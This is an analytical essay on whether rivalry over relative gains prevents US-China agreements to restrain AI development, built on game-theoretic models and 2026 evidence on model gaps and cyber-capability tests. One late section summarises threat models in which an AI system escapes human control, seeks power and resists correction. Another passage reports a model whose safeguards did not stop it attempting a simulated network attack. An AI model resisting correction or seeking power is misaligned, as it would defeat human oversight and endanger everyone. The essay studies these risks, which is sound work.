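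A purely defensive state would have some of this aversion to risk automatically, because being 20 points behind hurts it and being 20 points ahead doesn't make up for that. If the equal split carries an even chance of 40 or 60 percent, the state refuses it once ψ passes 0.83. Pessimism could have the same effect as risk aversion. If A's and B's experts each expect their own side to end up with 40 percent, both governments refuse at any ψ above two thirds, even if each is willing to go by its best estimate.

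Better information would therefore widen the range of agreements both sides accept. Reducing the error from 10 points to 5 raises the highest weight at which a safe deal exists from 0.67 to 0.82. Keohane and Martin (1995) argue in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that realists, who hold that states must assume the worst in an uncertain world, ought to value anything that reduces the uncertainty. International institutions can help by showing states how gains are divided, for instance by disclosing alliance members' military spending and capacities. Keohane and Martin admit that scholars still need to find out when institutions can supply such information reliably.

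Inspections in an AI agreement could show each side how the gains are split, as well as catch violations. But this would help the agreement last only if the true split fell within the range both sides accept. Two governments that each believed they had an even deal might keep it for years, until good inspections showed one of them that it was getting 35 percent of the gains.

### Keeping the agreement

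The weight also affects whether states keep a deal they have signed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with yearly payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state with weight ψ values a year of mutual restraint at 3 − 3ψ and a year of mutual racing at 1 − ψ. A year of racing alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets 0 and the state has nothing to subtract.

If the rival responds to cheating by racing from then on, keeping the agreement pays when

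(3 − 3ψ)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 − ψ)/(1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor, the least weight on future payoffs at which restraint holds:

δ* = (2 + 3ψ)/(4 + ψ).

Taylor derived the general form of this condition, which applies to any prisoner's dilemma. As the table below shows, δ* rises with ψ because the immediate gain from cheating grows and the yearly loss that follows shrinks.

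| ψ | Immediate gain from cheating | Loss in each later year | δ* | Expected length of the game in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |

The last column applies if a state discounts the future only because the game might end, so that δ is the chance that it continues for another year. If the arrival of AGI ended the game, as Abraham and colleagues assume, two states with a weight of 0.8 could sustain restraint only if they put the yearly chance of AGI at about 8 percent or less. With a weight of 0, the limit would be 50 percent.

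These figures assume that a single violation ends cooperation permanently. Many discussions of reciprocity instead assume tit-for-tat, where a state copies what its rival did in the previous round. A cheater can exploit this by racing one year, restraining the next while its rival retaliates, and then racing again. Taylor calculates how patient states must be for this alternation to bring no advantage either. With the same payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (2 + 3ψ)/(3 + 2ψ), so the minimum δ is 0.67 when ψ is 0 and 0.96 when ψ is 0.8. Milder retaliation therefore requires more patience from both sides.

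Taylor expects slow retaliation to make cooperation harder too, as when a state must train people or obtain equipment before it can change course. A government that discovered a secret training run might need many months to gather the chips and staff to respond. If a cheater can race for two years before its rival responds, δ* rises to the square root of its earlier value, reaching 0.71 for states that ignore the gap and 0.96 for states that give it a weight of 0.8.

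All of this depends on the cheater valuing its lead. A purely defensive state values racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 3, however much it dislikes being behind, because it isn't behind in either case. Its δ* under permanent retaliation therefore stays at 0.50. Its dislike of being behind instead lowers the value of keeping the agreement while its rival cheats. It would insist on strict verification before signing, but it would have no extra temptation to cheat. Grieco's description of states as defensive and his formula therefore lead to different conclusions about whether agreements will last.

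### What larger stakes change

AI could become far more important without affecting any of these results. Doubling every payoff doesn't change the ratio that decides whether A signs. In the repeated game, the doubled payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 give

δ* = (4 + 6ψ)/(8 + 2ψ),

which equals (2 + 3ψ)/(4 + ψ). The temptation to cheat has doubled, but so has the punishment. Larger stakes narrow agreement only if they come with a higher ψ or change the payoffs relative to one another.

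Powell's model is consistent with this, because a bigger prize makes an attack more tempting there only when the cost of fighting doesn't grow with it. In the earlier example, where the deal raised B's chance of winning a war to 60 percent, A could sign safely if fighting cost 30. If the gains and the value of each state's territory double, from 100 to 200, while the odds and the cost of fighting stay the same, B would get 0.6 × 400 − 30, or 210, by attacking. That is more than the 200 it already holds, so A refuses. If the cost of fighting doubles as well, B would get only 180, so A signs.

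AI might make it much better to race alone and much worse to be left behind. Suppose the state that races alone gets 10 instead of 5, and its rival gets −5 instead of 0, while the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing stay the same.

| ψ | δ* with the original payoffs | δ* when racing alone gives 10 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

States that don't care about the gap now need a discount factor of 0.78, the same as states that gave the gap a weight of 0.5 needed before. Someone who saw only that agreements had become harder to keep could not tell whether AI had made governments more worried about their rivals or had made cheating more profitable for governments that care only about their own gains.

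The repeated game also assumes that payoffs stay the same every year, whatever happened before. Taylor calls this perhaps the most important weakness of his own model. He thinks cooperation would be easier if the players shared a resource that shrank with overuse, because the gains from cheating would fall over time. An AI race could instead make cooperation harder. If one year of racing alone gave a state a permanent lead worth 5 every year, its rival could no longer punish it, and no discount factor below 1 would sustain restraint, even with a weight of 0. Fearon similarly argues that reciprocity can fail when today's gains shift bargaining power so far that retaliation no longer works.

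A deal can also become more acceptable if it gives both states extra benefits in similar amounts. Keohane and Martin read Snidal as showing that relative gains have little effect when the possible absolute gains are substantial. Under the formula, larger gains alone don't make relative gains matter less, since 100 and 150 are as uneven as 10 and 15. But if a deal worth 10 and 15 gives each state another 20, the gains become 30 and 35, the ratio rises to 0.86, and a state with a weight of 0.8 accepts the deal.

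According to Snidal, concern for relative gains also matters much less when the states do not start in a prisoner's dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, for example, mutual restraint might be worth 5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1, and restraining alone 0. Until ψ, the weight on relative gains, reaches 0.4, each state still prefers restraint if it expects its rival to restrain, so neither has to threaten the other. Above 0.4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one. At a weight of 0.8, δ* is 0.71, compared with 0.92 when the states started in a dilemma.

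Chicken is less robust. Taylor shows that it also becomes a prisoner's dilemma when players care enough about their lead. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 3, restraining alone 1 and mutual racing 0. The game then changes at a weight of just 0.2 on the lead. A state that would have given way to avoid mutual racing now prefers to race, because its rival would get 5 if it gave way.

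### When more than two states matter

Snidal's 1991 result is that relative gains matter most between two states and less as the number grows. An example with a third state, C, illustrates why. Suppose A subtracts 0.8 times the average gain of the other two states from its own gain, and is again considering the deal that gives A 10 and B 15, while C gets nothing. The average is 7.5, so A values the deal at 10 − 6, or 4, and signs. With only two states, A would have valued it at −2. The deal is worth more to A with three states because A still falls 5 behind B but also moves 10 ahead of C.

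Taylor uses the same kind of average in his many-player version of the game. With n states, each rival's gain has a weight of ψ/(n − 1). If ψ is 0.8, the weight on a single partner falls to 0.4 among three states and 0.2 among five. The range of agreements acceptable to two of them then widens from 0.11 with two states to 0.43 with three and 0.67 with five.

A third state also makes refusal riskier. If A rejects the deal, B may sign one with C and leave A behind both. Fearon argues that the risk of exclusion discourages states from holding out for better terms, at least if the others can go ahead without them. During the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty to create a single European market, the French and German leaders repeatedly raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves when talks with Britain stalled.

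Even then, relative gains may influence who cooperates with whom. Snidal thinks this is possible when a few states dominate international politics. Suppose A could instead sign a deal with C in which each gains 9. At a weight of 0.8, A values this deal at 9 − 3.6, or 5.4, so it prefers the deal with C to the one with B, even though A itself gains less.

In the 1993 exchange between Grieco and colleagues, Snidal defended his analysis against the charge that it assumed the realist problem away. He added a proof meant to show that the effect of the number of states doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

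A realist could object that the averaging in the example above assumes A worries about B and C equally. If A puts a weight of 0.8 on B and none on C, adding C changes nothing, and A still refuses. On Powell's account, a state fears gains that a rival could use against it, so it has little reason to average a hostile great power with a distant small one. The count should then include only serious rivals, and for AI that number depends on how far the contest involves only the United States and China.

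Mosher challenges Snidal's result on different grounds. He points out that new states now usually form when an existing one breaks up. Taking this into account and measuring gains as percentages, he finds that relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. A successor state is smaller than the one it came from, so the same gain is a larger percentage of what it has. A benefit of 15 is 15 percent for a state of size 100 but 30 percent for a successor half as large. The argument also yields predictions about mergers, such as European integration, and breakups, such as that of the Soviet Union.

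Adding states to an agreement helps least when one cheater could get ahead of all the others. Suppose ten states all restrain and get 3 each, but any of them could race alone, get 5 and leave the other nine with 0. The cheater's average rival then gets 0, as it would if there were only one rival, so δ* is the same as in the game between two states. A decisive advantage in AI would have roughly this effect. A worldwide limit might then be no easier to enforce than a bilateral one, and it could be harder, because each state would have more rivals to watch. Taylor considers cooperation less likely in large groups mainly because monitoring is harder there, and cooperation survives only if enough members can monitor the others and make their own restraint depend on what they see.

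## Does AI's growing value make rivals care more about the gap?

If AI doubles everything two rivals stand to gain, each accepts and refuses the same deals as before. AI raises the relative-gains weight ψ only if it makes each unit of a rival's gain more dangerous. Powell's model suggests a way to test for this. Suppose B comes out of a deal ahead of A, and every unit of the gap would let B take r units from A later, provided B can actually use its power. Let u be the chance that it can. If the same is true in reverse when A is ahead, A's expected payoff from the deal is

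V − ru(W − V).

This is Grieco's formula with k equal to ru, so ψ = ru/(1 + ru). In the earlier example, B's extra 5 let it demand territory worth 30, so r is 6. B could carry out its threat when fighting cost 10, so u was 1 and ψ was 0.86. When fighting cost 30, it could not, so u and ψ were both 0.

People who expect AI to sharpen the rivalry usually cite its military uses, the chance that a lead will compound, the prospect of a decisive advantage, or the difficulty of telling who is ahead. Each of these could raise r or u, but some may only increase the stakes.

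The formula covers only two states, which suits frontier AI fairly well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades, and it counts several organisations near the frontier in each country. The hardware is less neatly divided, since Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Both countries' AI therefore depends partly on an island they could end up fighting over. With so few serious rivals, bringing smaller states into a deal would do little to reduce either government's worry about the other.

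### Civilian models as weapons

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a general-purpose model. Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of whether it could attack computer networks. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A real attack would be harder, since the simulated network had no active defenders and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

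The same model that writes a company's software can also attack another company's servers, so this conversion happens with almost no delay. Cyberattacks probably raise u as well as r, because a state can use them without starting a war, and sometimes without the victim finding out who was responsible.

The gap in attack skills can also be much wider than the gap in general ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. But when AISI and CAISI tested whether K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Two countries could therefore be nearly level in civilian AI but far apart in the skills that worry them most.

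In Brookings' 2025 essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Michael O'Hanlon expects AI to affect physical warfare soonest through intelligence, battle management and the coordination of robotic swarms. In a war over Taiwan, either side might have to assign interceptors to hundreds or thousands of incoming missiles and drones at once, which O'Hanlon thinks human commanders could not do unaided.

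Most military uses of AI take much longer to put into practice than a cyberattack, though. Fearon makes this point in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how to use it. Fearon suspects that the largest military benefits will go to whichever country makes its defense industry most efficient, which probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a similar argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to lead to military dominance quickly.

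Slow adoption reduces the value of a short lead. If a new weapon takes two years to reach the troops and the rival is six months behind in AI, the rival will have comparable AI 18 months before the weapon enters service. The rival can spend that time developing its own version or a defense.

But slow adoption may not favor the country with the best models. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, research and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. If Chan is right, and if turning AI into power depends mainly on how widely a country uses it, China could trail in models but still gain more power from AI. China would then have to worry about the gap in models, and the US about the gap in how widely AI is used.

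### Does nuclear deterrence still hold?

Fearon's main argument is about u, the chance that a state can use its advantage. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth would not let a country seize much territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

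AI could change this only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If a strike took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all worked would be about 37 percent. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys and protect its command systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle in small nuclear devices or release them from underwater vehicles near a port.

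If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons hold ψ down even when AI converts into power very efficiently. Suppose AI raises r from 6 to 60 but deterrence keeps u at 2 percent. Then ru rises from 0.12 to 1.2, and ψ from 0.11 to 0.55. A still signs the deal that gives it 10 and B 15, but it would now refuse any deal that gave it less than 55 percent of what B gained.

Fearon does not claim that u is zero. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war, and older wars to wrestling matches. In a nuclear conflict, how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength, but conventional strength still counts in disputes over limited territory. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state with a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could shut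 down its opponent's communications, at least for a while. Fearon expects AI to favor defenders on the whole, because attackers must cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting will expose them.

A nuclear-armed government may therefore give different weights to different gains by a rival. It can ignore gains that would help the rival only in invading its homeland, because its nuclear weapons already deter an invasion. It has more reason to object to gains that would help in a blockade, a fight over an island or a campaign of cyberattacks.

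### Would a lead compound?

If AI speeds up AI research, a country that is slightly ahead may pull further ahead even if the deal doesn't add to its lead. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody slows AI down. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. The lag could therefore get shorter in months while the gap in capability grew.

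Compounding by itself doesn't raise ψ, and if it multiplied both sides' gains equally, A's decision wouldn't change. But suppose B's early lead helps it grow faster, so that gains of 10 for A and 15 for B become 100 and 300. The ratio of A's gain to B's falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and A refuses even if ψ is only 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the original gains would conclude that ψ had risen above 0.67, when A had only looked further ahead.

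So far, evidence from 2026 mostly counts against a compounding American lead. DW, the German broadcaster, says China has gone from as much as five years behind to just a few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight models in the tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese.

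Testers mostly see models only around the time of release, so these comparisons could miss a lead that a laboratory was compounding by using its best model internally for months. AISI also warns that its result does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. K3 failed to take over any of the 41 targets in July, which suggests that it had not yet matched that jump.

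A lead is hard to keep partly because following is easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that each advance at the frontier may take more computing power and data than the last, while a laggard can train its model on the answers of a better one. This is called distillation, and it needs only ordinary paid access to the better model. Distillation may have limits, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it could explain why K3 did so much worse than those models on the hardest cyber tasks.

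Espionage might close the rest of the gap. On a common five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined, well-funded state. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would have the model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Toby Ord, drawing on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects key ideas to leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind.

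Leaks change how a deal's gains are split. If a fifth of each country's gain reaches the other through copying, theft or open weights, gains of 10 and 15 become 13 and 17. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.76, enough for a state with a weight of 0.7 to accept a deal it would otherwise reject. Theft may make the victim angrier and less willing to sign anything, but it also makes falling behind less permanent for both countries.

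### A lead that ends the contest

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the strongest reasons for a state to fear coming second. They distinguish a "strategic monopoly", in which the state that controls superintelligence dominates all others, from "subnuclear dominance", in which it gains the upper hand but its rivals keep a working nuclear deterrent. They expect states to act to preserve their relative power, which could mean sabotaging or even attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

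Subnuclear dominance is harder for Fearon to rule out. His case rests on what it would take to conquer a nuclear power, but a state might lose trade, allies or regional influence without being invaded. He does argue that nuclear states can resist coercion over truly vital interests, and he points out that America's vast superiority has not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

Small gaps matter unusually much in a contest that can end for good. Suppose A has 200 to lose, and each unit of the gap adds one percentage point to the chance that B reaches a decisive advantage and takes everything. A then expects to lose 2 for every unit of the gap, so ru is 2 and ψ is 0.67, and A is indifferent to the deal that gives A 10 and B 15. If each unit added two points, ψ would be 0.8 and A would refuse. B doesn't have to be likely to win in either case, as the deal's gap of 5 raises B's chance by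 only 5 points in the first and 10 in the second.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that small gaps have this effect. They imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that at some level a lead of even one level is enough to dominate. If domination takes a large lead, a deal that moved B slightly ahead would add almost nothing to B's chance of achieving it, and ψ would stay low until the gap was large. The laggard would also have time to steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

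They argue that without a decisive advantage to serve as a finish line, there is no race in the strict sense. Similarly, there is no "GDP race", because a country that falls behind in wealth can still catch up.

They also revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma to reflect these doubts. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They then reduce racing alone to 3 and mutual racing to 1, to account for the dangers of racing and the lower odds of domination. Racing is no longer a dominant strategy, because a state whose rival shows restraint gets 3 whether it races or not. But this holds only if states ignore relative gains. With a weight of ψ, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3ψ and racing alone is still worth 3, so any weight above zero makes racing dominant again. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the exact numbers matter little.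 Their argument is much stronger if doubts about a decisive advantage also bring ψ close to zero, or make racing alone clearly worse than mutual restraint.

Washington and Beijing may disagree about whether AI could give one side a decisive advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, while Chan's account of Chinese policy includes no point at which one side wins. If both descriptions are accurate, the United States has more reason to care about small gaps, even though it is ahead, because a leader that thinks a decisive advantage is possible fears being overtaken at the last moment. A follower that doesn't expect such an advantage may be content to stay a few months behind.

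Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. That would keep ψ low for now, but ψ could rise suddenly if one side's AI visibly began to improve itself, which is when a new agreement would be most urgent.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Governments can count each other's missiles more easily than they can measure each other's AI. In 2026, estimates of China's lag varied by a factor of four or more, even for models released within a few months of each other. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own estimate. Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) relays opinions from Arena co-founder Ion Stoica and an unnamed Anthropic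 executive from the week of K3's release. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report that Mozilla published in September.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, general ability | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | DeepSeek V4, general ability | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
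| Stoica, in Guancha | Open models after Kimi K3 | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic executive, in Guancha | Claude's lead over Chinese rivals | 6 to 12 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | about 4 months |

The newest figure, from December, appears in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. A lag of roughly three to eight months seems a fair reading of the evidence. CFR warned that the true gap might be widening even as Chinese models improved.

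Estimates of the gap depend partly on who makes them and how. The developer of GLM-5.2 rated it between two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI (2026) placed it below the older Opus 4.6 on a test the model could not have seen in training. A trend line can hide a sudden change in either direction, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, reports both the current gap and a longer trend.

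Uncertainty about the size of the gap does not by itself raise ψ, and it can keep a government calm. Axios reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. K3 upset those estimates and changed policymakers' view of the gap, but it gave them no new reason to care more about each unit of it.

Uncertainty does raise ψ when governments assume the worst about what a rival can do with its AI. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise would still act on a high u. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent.

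Rivals have made such a mistake before. In the Brookings collection, David Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defense officials in both Washington and Beijing were nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, even though they broadly understood how unreliable AI was at the time.

The overlap between civilian and military AI makes the worst case harder to dismiss. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that the two are often functionally identical, so checking on one means looking into a rival's military and economic secrets. A government that can't tell which of its rival's systems are military may treat them all as military. Suppose only 3 of B's 15 units have any military use. If A knew which 3, it would worry only about those, but if it doesn't, it may worry about all 15. Vaynman and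 Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to mark military systems, such as distinct hardware, so that outsiders can tell them apart. By this logic, marking would lower ψ without slowing AI down.

Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress might help by shortening the years before AGI, which are the most dangerous because nobody knows what rivals have. Brundage disagrees, since companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent. If both sides hid their progress, a faster race would only make their estimates of each other go out of date sooner.

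### Would abundance make shares matter less?

AI might also make both countries so rich that neither cares much what the other has. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that scarcity will largely disappear as a source of conflict, but cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's opposing argument that AI cannot end scarcity.

Bigger numbers alone don't change ψ, but abundance could help indirectly by changing what a state could gain or lose from using force. An extra trillion dollars means less to a country that already has more than it can use, while losing its largest cities would be at least as terrible as before. War would then offer less gain for the same loss, so u would fall.

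Abundance eases rivalry only over things AI can make more plentiful. AI can't let both countries control Taiwan or have the stronger navy. Computing power may also stay scarce, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a currency of economic power. Each country could spend its new wealth on more chips and weapons, which would leave both richer but feeling no safer. Abundance probably lowers ψ for agreements about medicines or trade, but much less for agreements to limit military AI.

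### Which beliefs raise the weight?

A government's beliefs about AI can make it harder to bargain with for quite different reasons, and only some of them involve ψ.

| What a government believes | What changes | Effect on ψ |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make both countries much richer | All payoffs grow together | None |
| Civilian models are ready-made cyber weapons | r rises, and u too if attacks carry little risk of war | Higher |
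| A small lead grows by itself | The same deal becomes more uneven over time | None directly, though it may look higher |
| A small lead could become decisive | Each unit of the gap puts everything at risk | Much higher |
| Nuclear deterrence will survive AI | u stays low for invasion, less so for smaller disputes | Lower |
| Rivals can copy any advance within months | Gains even out | None directly, but more deals are acceptable |
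| Nobody can tell who is ahead | Estimates spread out | Higher only if the government assumes the worst |

Because ψ depends on r multiplied by u, believing that AI will be powerful isn't enough to raise ψ much. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years but agrees with Fearon about deterrence should put less weight on a rival's gains than someone who expects only modest progress but thinks AI will be usable in a fight over Taiwan.

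Cyber power is the best-supported reason for rivals to care more about the gap (a higher ψ) in 2026. Tests show that general-purpose models already add to it, and nuclear weapons are less of a deterrent there. The prospect of a decisive advantage would raise ψ most, but the evidence for it is the weakest because it requires a lasting lead, and rivals a few months apart have so far kept catching up. AI's economic value, which accounts for much of the talk about its importance, gives neither government a reason to care about the gap unless it expects the other to turn the money into power.

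## Can a danger to both sides outweigh the fear of falling behind?

A state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would not care whether both prospered or both were ruined. The gap is 0 whether both countries gain 100 or both lose 100. Governments do care whether their own countries survive, so a relative-gains weight (ψ) of 1 can't describe how they would treat a danger to both.

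Lower weights produce a milder version of the same problem. With a weight of 0.8, a state that loses 100 adds back 80 if its rival also loses 100, so it counts the disaster as only −20. Whether a real government would reason like this depends on why it cares about the gap. On Powell's account, it fears that its rival will use its gains against it. If a disaster destroys both countries, neither can use gains against the other, so the rival's ruin does not offset the state's own. If both survive but are weaker, the rival is less of a threat, and some of the discount makes sense.

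In models of an AI race, the most important shared danger is that an AI system escapes human control and pursues goals nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and developers mostly don't know which one a system has learned. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race increases the danger because developers can build advanced AI faster and more easily if they ignore safety.

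### Rivalry in the first models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by skimping on safety. Its enmity parameter represents how much the teams mind losing to one another. At the highest level, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster that harms everyone. More enmity and more teams can each make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, letting the teams know more about each other's progress can also raise the risk.

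*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, qualifies the result about information by finding that rivals who learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. It also finds that a race is usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory. This fits the worry that small gaps matter most when AI could give one side a decisive advantage.

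A more recent model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), uses a payoff almost identical to V − ψW. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is the "rivalry coefficient". Safer AI takes longer to build, so both countries cut safety to the lowest workable level. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

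Rivalry contributes very little to this result, though. Under the formula, a country that slows down loses capability and gets nothing in return, so it would race even if ψ were 0. If both countries slow down by one unit, each loses 1 and gets back only ψ, so both are worse off whenever ψ is below 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would do better by holding back together, which is true here only if ψ is above 1. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, so it doesn't show whether governments that feared one would still race.

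### How large must the danger be?

Abraham and colleagues include the danger in the payoffs. In their model, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > expected harm,

where x is the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. In the earlier example, with prizes of 10 and 2 and x at 0.25, the left side gives the threshold of 2.

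The countries in this model care only about their own payoffs, but the model can easily include a weight on relative gains. If both stay cautious, each gets 6. If one accelerates alone, it expects 8 minus the harm and its rival expects 4 minus the harm. The table shows how large the harm must be to keep both cautious with that weight added.

| ψ | Harm needed if the rival's ruin is a consolation | Harm needed if it isn't |
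|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 1 | no amount is enough | 4 |

In the middle column, the harm has to grow by a factor of (1 + ψ)/(1 − ψ), the same factor by which concern about the gap shrinks the range of acceptable agreements. In the right-hand column the factor is only 1 + ψ, so the harm never has to be more than twice as large. The middle column applies to a government that dislikes gaps for their own sake. The right-hand column applies to one that fears what its rival might do with its gains, at least for dangers that neither country would survive. So the case for restraint is much stronger if Powell is right about where the concern comes from.

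Abraham and colleagues also calculate how much benefit caution must bring in the rounds before AGI arrives. Suppose the harm is 1, so that accelerating alone brings a net benefit of 1 if AGI arrives. If countries choose one pace and keep to it, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each round, caution is stable only if it brings at least 0.25 more benefit than accelerating alone in each round before AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, it must bring at least 1 more. Ordinary benefits from careful development can therefore sustain a deal while AGI still seems distant.

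Under the model's assumptions, one country accelerating is as dangerous as both doing so, so once a rival accelerates, staying cautious makes nobody safer and the best response is always to accelerate too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a different model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

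### Would a state break a deal it had already made?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from an agreement that is already in force. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, and they ask when a state would still cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement when it finds out, and an open race follows. Winning that race is worth more than 1, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side cheats if

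value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A state would then cheat only if it thought it had more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance closer to 50 percent, because the other side can respond before the cheater gets far ahead. If winning is worth 2, however, a 56 percent chance is enough to make cheating attractive.

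If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold probability at 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67 percent in their example. But their inequality implies 1 minus that number, or 33 percent, so their model is more favourable to agreement than their text suggests.

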